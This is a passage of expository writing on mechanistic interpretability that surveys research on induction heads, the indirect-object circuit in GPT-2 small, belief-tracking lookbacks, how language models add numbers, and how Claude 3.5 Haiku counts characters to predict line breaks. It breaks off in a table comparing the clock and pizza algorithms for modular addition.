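The marks change the induction head's keys. The score between positions i and j is xᵢW_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ, and xⱼ now includes xⱼ₋₁W, which the previous-token head added. The score therefore has a term xᵢW_QW_Kᵀ(xⱼ₋₁W)ᵀ, which is large when the token before position j is the same as the token at position i. A one-layer model has no earlier head to leave the marks, so its heads can find the earlier "Durs" but can't use it to find the token that came next.

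Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, although the patterns of ordinary English could not have helped. They also checked the weights. The matching step needs a matrix that gives identical tokens a high score, and the copying step needs one that makes each token raise its own logit. Such matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and those of the induction heads did. This check is imperfect because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. Together with the random-token test, though, it is strong evidence that they recovered the algorithm, since each step corresponds to a part of the model and the weights are consistent with it.

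*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of how induction heads form in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. It proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and finds that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

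### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

Large models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads produce most in-context learning. The heads might complete approximate patterns as well as exact ones. Given a French sentence and the start of its English translation, for example, a head could find the French word that corresponds to the current English one, then make a translation of the next French word a more likely output.

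Researchers couldn't easily check the weights of models with many layers and MLPs, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and raise that token's logit. Researchers can use this definition to find induction heads, but it doesn't explain how they work.

Olsson and colleagues' main evidence came from 34 transformers that they followed through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They report that in models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, just as the induction heads formed. Changing the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when the improvement occurred.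 Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had only correlational evidence, which they rated "medium".

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival candidate, function vector heads. Suppose a prompt gives "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" and the model answers "small". The outputs of function vector heads, averaged over many such prompts, form a vector that represents the task "give the opposite". Adding that vector can make the model do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had found that some, but not all, of these heads in GPT-J behave like induction heads on random repeated tokens.

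Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average for the task, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They then compared the top 2% of heads by function vector score with the top 2% by induction score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. However, function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly for function vector score.

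This correlation matters because ablating the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. In their first test, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples, though less than ablating function vector heads did. They then repeated the test, but when ablating one kind of head, they spared the top 2% of the other. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads still reduced it a lot. In the smallest model, ablating either kind had about the same effect.

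The result partly depends on the measure. When measured by Olsson and colleagues' comparison of late and early tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models got larger. The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than they seem to, because predicting the 500th token of a web page is a different skill from working out a task from ten examples.

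Induction heads still matter for tasks that depend on repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely weakened one with 3 billion. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

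Induction heads may also help function vector heads to develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads and gradually changed, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suspect that induction helps models develop the more complex mechanism. Another possibility they consider is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. That fits less well with how much accuracy drops when they ablate function vector heads with low induction scores. Their experiments show which heads matter for learning from examples, but not what algorithm computes the function vector.

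### Mary and John

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finds it. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

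A simple algorithm would be to find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that do roughly this:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark "went" with the "John" before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
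| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", read this signal and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

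The S stands for the subject, John. The circuit uses the induction heads' output as a signal that John has appeared before, and where. This is unexpected, because the usual account would have these heads predict "went" after the second "John".

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Ordinary activation patching shows a head's total effect, including everything that later heads do differently as a result. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads affect each other directly, so they developed path patching:

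1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original again, but give one head, the sender, its output from the altered sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what now reaches the receiver, such as the query of a later head.
3. Run the original once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the change in the logit gap.

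Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver, which led them to the name movers. These heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. They also copy names in general. When the researchers multiplied a name's early activation by a name mover's weights, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Next they used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. They then used those heads' values as the receiver and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. Using the induction heads' keys as the receiver, they found the previous-token heads.

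The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for its position. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with other names or a different order, which gave these logit gaps:

| Name signal | Normal position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
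| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative gap means that the model prefers "John". Reversing the position signal is enough to make the gap negative, but reversing the name signal is not. Makelov and colleagues later looked for the position signal in a single direction. The signal probably encodes how far apart the two Johns are, because adding text before the sentence made no difference.

### How good is the explanation?

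Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit gap fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit gap, so ranking circuits by faithfulness can put them in the wrong order.

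The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should still behave alike. They did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when the researchers searched for the sets that made the two differ most, they found some that left them 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original gap. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody knows what the model does without them. The smaller circuit did just as badly in this search and also failed the easier versions of the test.

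The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. A head passes if removing it makes a difference once some set of other heads has also been removed. All 26 passed, but removing some of them changed the logit gap by only about 1% of its original size.

Completeness is hard to achieve because backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit gap fell by only 5%. Of the eight backup heads they identified, four normally behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally, one prefers the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. They suspect the model learned this redundancy because it was trained with dropout.

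They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model looks for a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it:

| Prompt | Logit gap | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence that repeats "John" | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence that repeats "Mary" | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The second row is a good control because it shows that the extra sentence does no harm by itself. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The circuit also doesn't fully explain the errors. On these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which never happened in the sentences the researchers had analysed. The model still gets most of these prompts right, which it would not do if it followed a rule of discarding every repeated name.

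GPT-2 small got only 79.7% of prompts right in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Some of the difference may come from scoring, because Wang and colleagues only checked whether the model ranked the right name above the wrong one. The 2026 paper doesn't test whether the circuit accounts for the failures.

This is a partial description of an algorithm. The main steps are well supported, but Wang and colleagues didn't explain how the S-inhibition heads choose where to attend or what the MLPs do. Removing any one MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

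### Narrow channels between heads

An S-inhibition head can write to 64 dimensions of the residual stream, but avoiding one of two names should take far fewer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the exact directions in GPT-2 small's weights. They started from a score that Elhage and colleagues had used to measure how strongly one head's output feeds into a later head:

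‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes, W₂ is the matrix through which the later head reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score didn't work well on whole heads, because pairs known to interact often scored no higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split W₁ into 64 rank-one pieces and scored each separately. The squared score of the whole head is a weighted average of its pieces' squared scores, so one high-scoring piece can easily have little effect on the total.

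In most S-inhibition heads, one or two pieces stood out. One piece of head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) scored five standard deviations above that head's average. A duplicate-token head fed into the S-inhibition heads through two pieces. But the method found no such piece between a previous-token head and an induction head, so either that connection is less narrow or singular value decomposition doesn't reveal its narrowness.

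To see whether the model uses these pieces, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more a name mover attends to "Mary" than to the first "John". The difference was normally about 0.7. It fell to about 0.3 when they kept only the best-connected piece of each S-inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they kept only the piece with the largest singular value. The size of a piece is therefore a poor guide to its importance, which here depends on whether a later head reads it.

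Each piece writes along a single line, so the researchers could also replace a head's output with a chosen point on that line. Moving the point one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made the name mover avoid the second. This happened whatever the names were, so the direction encodes a name's position in the sentence.

When Merullo and colleagues patched these directions between sentences, they removed 97.5% of the logit gap and flipped 35% of the answers. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the task did somewhat better, removing 111.5% of the gap and flipping 45.1% of the answers. The comparison is encouraging because Merullo and colleagues read their directions from the weights without training them on the task, so the directions are less likely to be artefacts of optimisation.

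### Running out of room for a list

They then asked whether the same channel affects longer lists. Their prompts list several objects to buy, then repeat all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows, and it tends to choose the last object whether or not that is right.

With more than two objects, one direction was not enough to select each of them, so Merullo and colleagues took three components from the S-inhibition heads and tried a grid of values for them. Different regions of the resulting three-dimensional space made the name mover attend to different places in the list. The regions shrank as the list grew, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

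When the researchers set the three values to a region that matched the right answer, accuracy on three objects rose from 64% to 86%. On eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model scores on four. This is good evidence that the channel can select items from a list. The intervention does not make the model better at finding the missing item, because the researchers had to know where the answer was to choose the region. Accuracy on eight objects was still low even with this help, which suggests that the channel itself is too crowded, but other parts of the model could also contribute to the errors.

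These results describe one step of an algorithm unusually well, but they don't explain how the model compares the two lists. Merullo and colleagues also found a single dominant piece between an inhibition head and a name mover in Pythia-160m, so the channel isn't unique to GPT-2. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also get worse as the lists grow, though more slowly, and nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

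### Who believes what

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied a more complicated task in a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must answer questions such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?"

They proposed that the model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then finds the answer with two lookups:

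1. At "beer", the model stores the labels of the character and object that go with it, (first, first). At "coffee", it stores (second, second). Each drink also has its own label.
2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model brings their labels, (second, second), to the last token of the prompt.
3. An attention head matches this pair to the pair stored at "coffee", and retrieves the label "second drink".
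4. A later head uses "second drink" to find the same position again, and this time retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each lookup a lookback. Like an induction head, it searches for a matching mark, but it compares two copies of a label that came from elsewhere in the text rather than comparing a mark with the current token.

The best test is of step 4. Take the story above, with the answer "coffee", and a second story that reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks. The same question about Carla now has the answer "tea", which is the first drink in that story. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token from the second story into the first:

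| Layers patched | New answer | What the activation seems to carry |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | The label "first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word "tea" |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions. It makes sense only if the patch carried the label "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. Copying the other story's answer would give "tea" instead. In the later layers, the patch produced the predicted answer in all 80 pairs of stories.

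They also tested a change that should not affect the model's answer. Changing the labels at the characters and objects should change both the pairs stored at the drinks and the pair from the question, so the two would still match. The answer mostly stayed the same. But when they held the activations at the drinks fixed, the same change made the model choose the other drink, with the effect appearing in layers 20 to 34.

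Prakash and colleagues repeated the main tests on subspaces. They recorded 500 activations at the relevant position, calculated their singular vectors, and trained a mask to select as few of these vectors as possible while still producing the predicted answer. For both patches at the last token, patching only the subspace had a similar effect to patching the whole activation. The labels therefore take up only a small part of the residual stream, as the position signal in GPT-2 small does.

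Prakash and colleagues come close to recovering an algorithm. They state it as pseudocode, match its variables to tokens and layers, and predict the results of changing them. Their account is less detailed than the one for modular addition because they don't derive the steps from the weights. The pseudocode also has no step for questions such as "What does Bob believe the cup contains?", where the labels match neither stored pair and the model should answer "unknown".

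The stories all have two characters, two objects and two drinks, so the experiments can't show whether the labels extend beyond two items. The researchers used only stories that the model got right, which excluded few because its accuracy was about 95%. They could repeat only some of the tests on a more varied set of stories, and they describe those results as preliminary.

The explanation is less complete when one character can see the other. If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model should also be able to answer questions about what Bob believes about the cup. Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback, which connects this sentence to the question. Patching the sentence alone worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone worked after layer 31. In between, they had to patch both, as expected if each held half of a matching pair.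 They think this lookback retrieves Carla's label, but with only two characters they couldn't determine exactly what it retrieves.

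## How do language models add numbers and count characters?

Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks drinks with labels that only have to match one another, but numbers also have sizes, and the sum of two numbers usually doesn't appear in the prompt. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 describe how language models add, and at first they seem to disagree.

### A bag of rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J solve short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is one token. It used only problems the model got right. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, on a scale where 1 matches the whole model and 0 matches a model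 with every part fixed at its average. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers were enough to produce the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation against both numbers in the problem. Many neurons follow a simple rule. One fires when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others fire when the first number is even, or when the answer has a certain remainder after division by a particular number. No single rule is enough to pick out an answer such as 158, but each rule that applies raises that answer's logit a little. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and argue that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

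They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that most activate it overlapped enough with those the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons follow at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, which was 95% beforehand, by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the rule covers and by less on other problems.

The rules explain mistakes less well. More neurons applied to the problems that the model gets wrong than to those it gets right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected fewer. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was only slightly weaker on the problems it gets wrong.

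The same neurons seem to work across problem formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found a core group of neurons in three Llama-3 models that is used for plain sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one fixed over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share a circuit that is sometimes in the wrong state. However, these neurons are in the layers where the answer first becomes readable, so the patch may have just copied the answer into the failed run.

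### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 77% to 98% right. Early in GPT-J, the activations for different numbers contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rises in a roughly straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two in one formula:

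h(a) ≈ C[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here h(a) is the activation for the number a, and C is a matrix fitted by regression. A circle stretched along a straight line is a helix, so the paper calls this shape a generalised helix.

They propose that the models add the angles at each period, as small networks do in modular addition. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that angle |
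|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195, … |

The period of 100 is enough to identify 95 in principle, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away. As in the small networks, the other periods help separate 95 from these neighbours. If the scores are again cosines and all four periods have equal weight, 95 scores 4 and its neighbours score 1.12. The next highest scores are then 3.81, for 85 and 105, which match 95 at every period except 100.

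To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the activation for the first number into a different sum. At the best layer, patching in the whole activation raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the first nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

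Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that into logits. They suspect that the MLPs add the angles using the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

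### Approximate size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph, which shows how a transcoder's latents influence one another on one prompt. They found two main paths:

| Step | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
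| Combine the numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method never carries a one, and the rough estimate only has to be within five of the right answer.

The middle row is necessary because each latent fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose a latent took the two numbers directly as input and fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same numbers in the same positions, so their weighted sums add up to the same total. The latent must therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model avoids this by first using latents for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, like entries in a memorised addition table.

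Anthropic's researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 instead gave 91, where the same reasoning would give 92. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the two separate paths than for the idea that Haiku adds the remaining digit to itself.

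The latent for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The correct year is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is much better evidence that the model reuses a calculation than the original sum alone.

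Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Haiku's answer described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same latents as before, so the model had used a different method from the school one it described. They point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic separately. The graph could still have missed a carrying step, because it leaves out some of the computation. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

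### Do the accounts conflict?

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models as Nikankin and colleagues and a close relative of a third, so differences between the models can't explain most of the disagreement. Much of it comes from describing the same computation at different levels. A neuron that fires when the answer ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, and its activation is also a wave with a period of 10. Haiku's last-digit path has the same role as the short-period waves, and its other path has the same role as the long-period wave and the straight line. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar division in earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, where MLP layers used low-frequency waves for approximate size and attention layers used high-frequency waves for the modular part.

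Some differences are real. The waves in the helix all repeat every 100, so a neuron that fires for answers between 150 and 180 but not between 50 and 80 would also need the helix's linear part. The helix also did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so it probably doesn't capture everything about how models represent numbers.

Each account also leaves something out:

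| Account | How much it reproduces | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | 96% of the model's performance with the circuit; 91% of top neurons fit a rule | Why the rules fail on some problems |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 86% of the patching effect with the helix; about 75% of performance with fitted neurons | How the MLPs add angles |
| Lindsey and colleagues | No overall score for addition | How attention patterns arise, and what the error terms contain |

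The percentages measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the accounts. The 96% is also a score for the circuit, so it doesn't test the descriptions of the rules.

The best evidence linking neurons to the helix comes from Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers. Ablating 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2% of that MLP, lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron writes to the plane for its own period, and the outputs of a group add up to a vector whose angle represents the sum.

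Each of Llama's neurons also multiplies two readings of the residual stream, after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, when the task involves months, weekdays or hours, one reading tracks the first number and the other tracks the second. The trigonometric identities require products like these. For plain addition, though, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings, so the multiplication step is still not fully explained.

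When Feucht and colleagues patched "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model became more likely to answer 14, and also 114. This fits the six periods, because 14 and 114 have the same angle at each of them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in calendar problems because those problems never require it.

### Carrying in longer sums

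These accounts cover short sums. Some newer models, such as Qwen3, split numbers into single digits and write the leftmost digit of the answer first, so they have to anticipate carries from columns they have not yet written. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They define a column's "carry potential" as the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus that of the column after it divided by 100, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, it is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry of 1.

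Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this number with some noise and then rounds it down. Errors should therefore be common just above and below whole numbers, and they were. The best fit had noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which gives a 16% chance of error at 0.95 and almost none at 0.5. This fit accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates. But a model that looked only one column ahead would also fail mainly in borderline cases, so the errors alone can't show that the carry is a continuous quantity.

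Wen and colleagues also pushed final-layer activations towards the cluster for the next digit, and found that a smaller push changed the answer in borderline cases. This adds little evidence about how the model calculates, since moving activations from the "4" cluster to the "5" cluster just before the output should change the answer whatever method the model used. They acknowledge that they have not located the circuit.

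Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested did poorly on long additions. Misaligning the numbers and getting a borderline carry wrong together accounted for 87.9% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These errors are consistent with a noisy carry, but they don't establish the mechanism.

Attempts to control a carry directly have mostly failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that neither a learned carry subspace nor copying short stretches of the residual stream supported a simple account of carrying. In the experiments on parasite features, rotations also failed to find a reliable carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. We would expect this if the model adds two-digit numbers by combining an approximate size with a last digit,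 since it would then have no carry to find, but the failed search doesn't rule one out.

### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, code and old documents often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text must predict where each line ends. Its input doesn't include the line width or the number of characters in each token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the line breaks well at every width.

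In the main example, the line width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model starts a new line. To do this, it has to count the characters in the current line, find the line width, compare the two, and check whether the next word fits.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after the second layer for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. Six components captured 95% of the variance between the averages. In these six dimensions, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve. Ten sparse latents cover the same curve, each active over a range of counts, with about two active at a time. The latents and the curve describe the same representation, but the curve is simpler to work with.

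The model stores the count along a curve, but a linear probe can still predict the count with an R² of 0.985 because the curve keeps moving forward in one direction. The high R² therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single straight direction.

### Why is the count curved?

Placing 150 counts on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. The model also rescales its activations, which removes much of the difference between vectors that point the same way but differ in length. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid these problems but take up 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise that keeps the vectors similar in length and leaves enough distance between neighbouring counts. Fitting the curve into so few dimensions makes it ripple, so the vectors for some distant counts are slightly more similar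 than those for closer ones.

The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. If an attention head's query and key were each a single number, the score would keep rising with the count, with no distinct change near the end of the line. With two dimensions, a head can rotate one curve relative to the other.

Suppose that a character count of n and a line width of n both lie at an angle of 2n° on a circle. An attention head turns the count forward by 10°, or five characters, before comparing it with the width. The score is then highest at a count of 45 for a width of 50, and at 75 for a width of 80, so the same weights detect the approaching end of a line of any width. The peak on this simple circle is too broad to be very useful, since a count of 35 still scores 0.94 out of 1 for a width of 50. The real curve bends more sharply, which narrows the peak.

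Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. They trained probes for every count and every width, then multiplied the probe vectors by the heads' query and key weights. This aligned the two previously unaligned curves, so that each count lined up with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer did not align them. When the count is a little below the width, the heads they found attend to the previous line break, where the model stores the width.

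One such head is not enough, since the first gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the heads' outputs add up to a curve on which the counts are evenly spaced. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in this representation of the remaining space.

Several attention heads also build the original character count. Five in the first layer estimate it from the number of tokens since the last line break, assuming an average of about four characters per token and correcting for longer or shorter tokens. Each head's output lies nearly along a straight line, but their combined output forms a curve. Their combined estimate has an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers.

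### Does the next word fit?

Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A straight boundary can then separate an eight-character word with ten characters left, which fits, from a ten-character word with eight left, which doesn't, so a later layer can decide whether a word fits using a weighted sum. If the model added both quantities along the same direction, it would represent both cases as 18 and couldn't distinguish them.

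Gurnee and colleagues found such a boundary from average activations in three dimensions. On real text, it had an AUC of 0.91, meaning a random line break scored higher than a random non-break 91% of the time. The boundary is therefore a good approximation, but they think the model must do something more complicated when the next word has several tokens.

They confirmed the main steps by changing the activations:

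- Ablating the count subspace in an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Ablating the subspace for the remaining space did the same.
- In the example with "aluminum", they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model started a new line.
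- The same kind of swap in the subspace for the remaining space also changed the prediction.

They also disrupted the model's prediction of a line break by inserting "@@" into the example. Some counting heads attend to "@@" as well as to line breaks, because "@@" marks positions in files that list changes to code. The insertion drew these heads' attention away from the line breaks. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and those that drew away more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, since knowing only that the model can count gives no reason to expect "@@" to matter.

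The study comes closer to an algorithm than the work on the helix because it explains an operation on the curve from the model's weights. A low-dimensional shape is a good place to look for a calculation, but researchers still have to find the parts of the model that write to it and read from it, as the month circle in Llama-3.1-8B showed. They may also need help finding the right shape. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes and patching at first because they looked for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned from sparse latents which quantities to look for.

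The researchers don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it deals with uncertainty about the count or the next word. They also give no score for how well all the steps together reproduce the model's line breaks.

Work on open models suggests that the method is only partly general. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break test, the probes and the PCA, and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves for bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found these curves where the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. Where it had to combine information from several positions or interpret meaning,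 the representations had more dimensions or no clear shape. The rotation was also 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B, so models with similar curves may not use them the same way.

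## Does one behaviour have one recoverable algorithm?

Researchers who study the same behaviour sometimes recover different algorithms. The networks may work differently, like the two small networks that return the larger of two numbers. One network may also have several correct descriptions, which seems to partly explain the differing accounts of how language models add. Or the tests may be too weak to rule out a wrong description. It can be hard to tell which explanation applies, even in networks small enough to study completely.

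### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms for the task. Both place the numbers on circles. "Clock", which Nanda and colleagues had already found, adds the two angles. "Pizza" averages the two points, a method that Yip and colleagues later explained in detail.

Suppose there are only 12 numbers, with 0 at an angle of 0° and 30° between neighbours:

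| Sum | Clock: combined point | Pizza: combined point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | 90°, distance 1 from the centre | 45°, distance 0.97 |
| 0 + 3 = 3 | 90°, distance 1 | 45°, distance 0.71 |
| 7 + 8 = 3 | 90°, distance 1 | 225°, distance 0.97 |
| 5 + 10 = 3 | 90°, distance 1 | 225°, distance 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240°, distance 1 | The centre |

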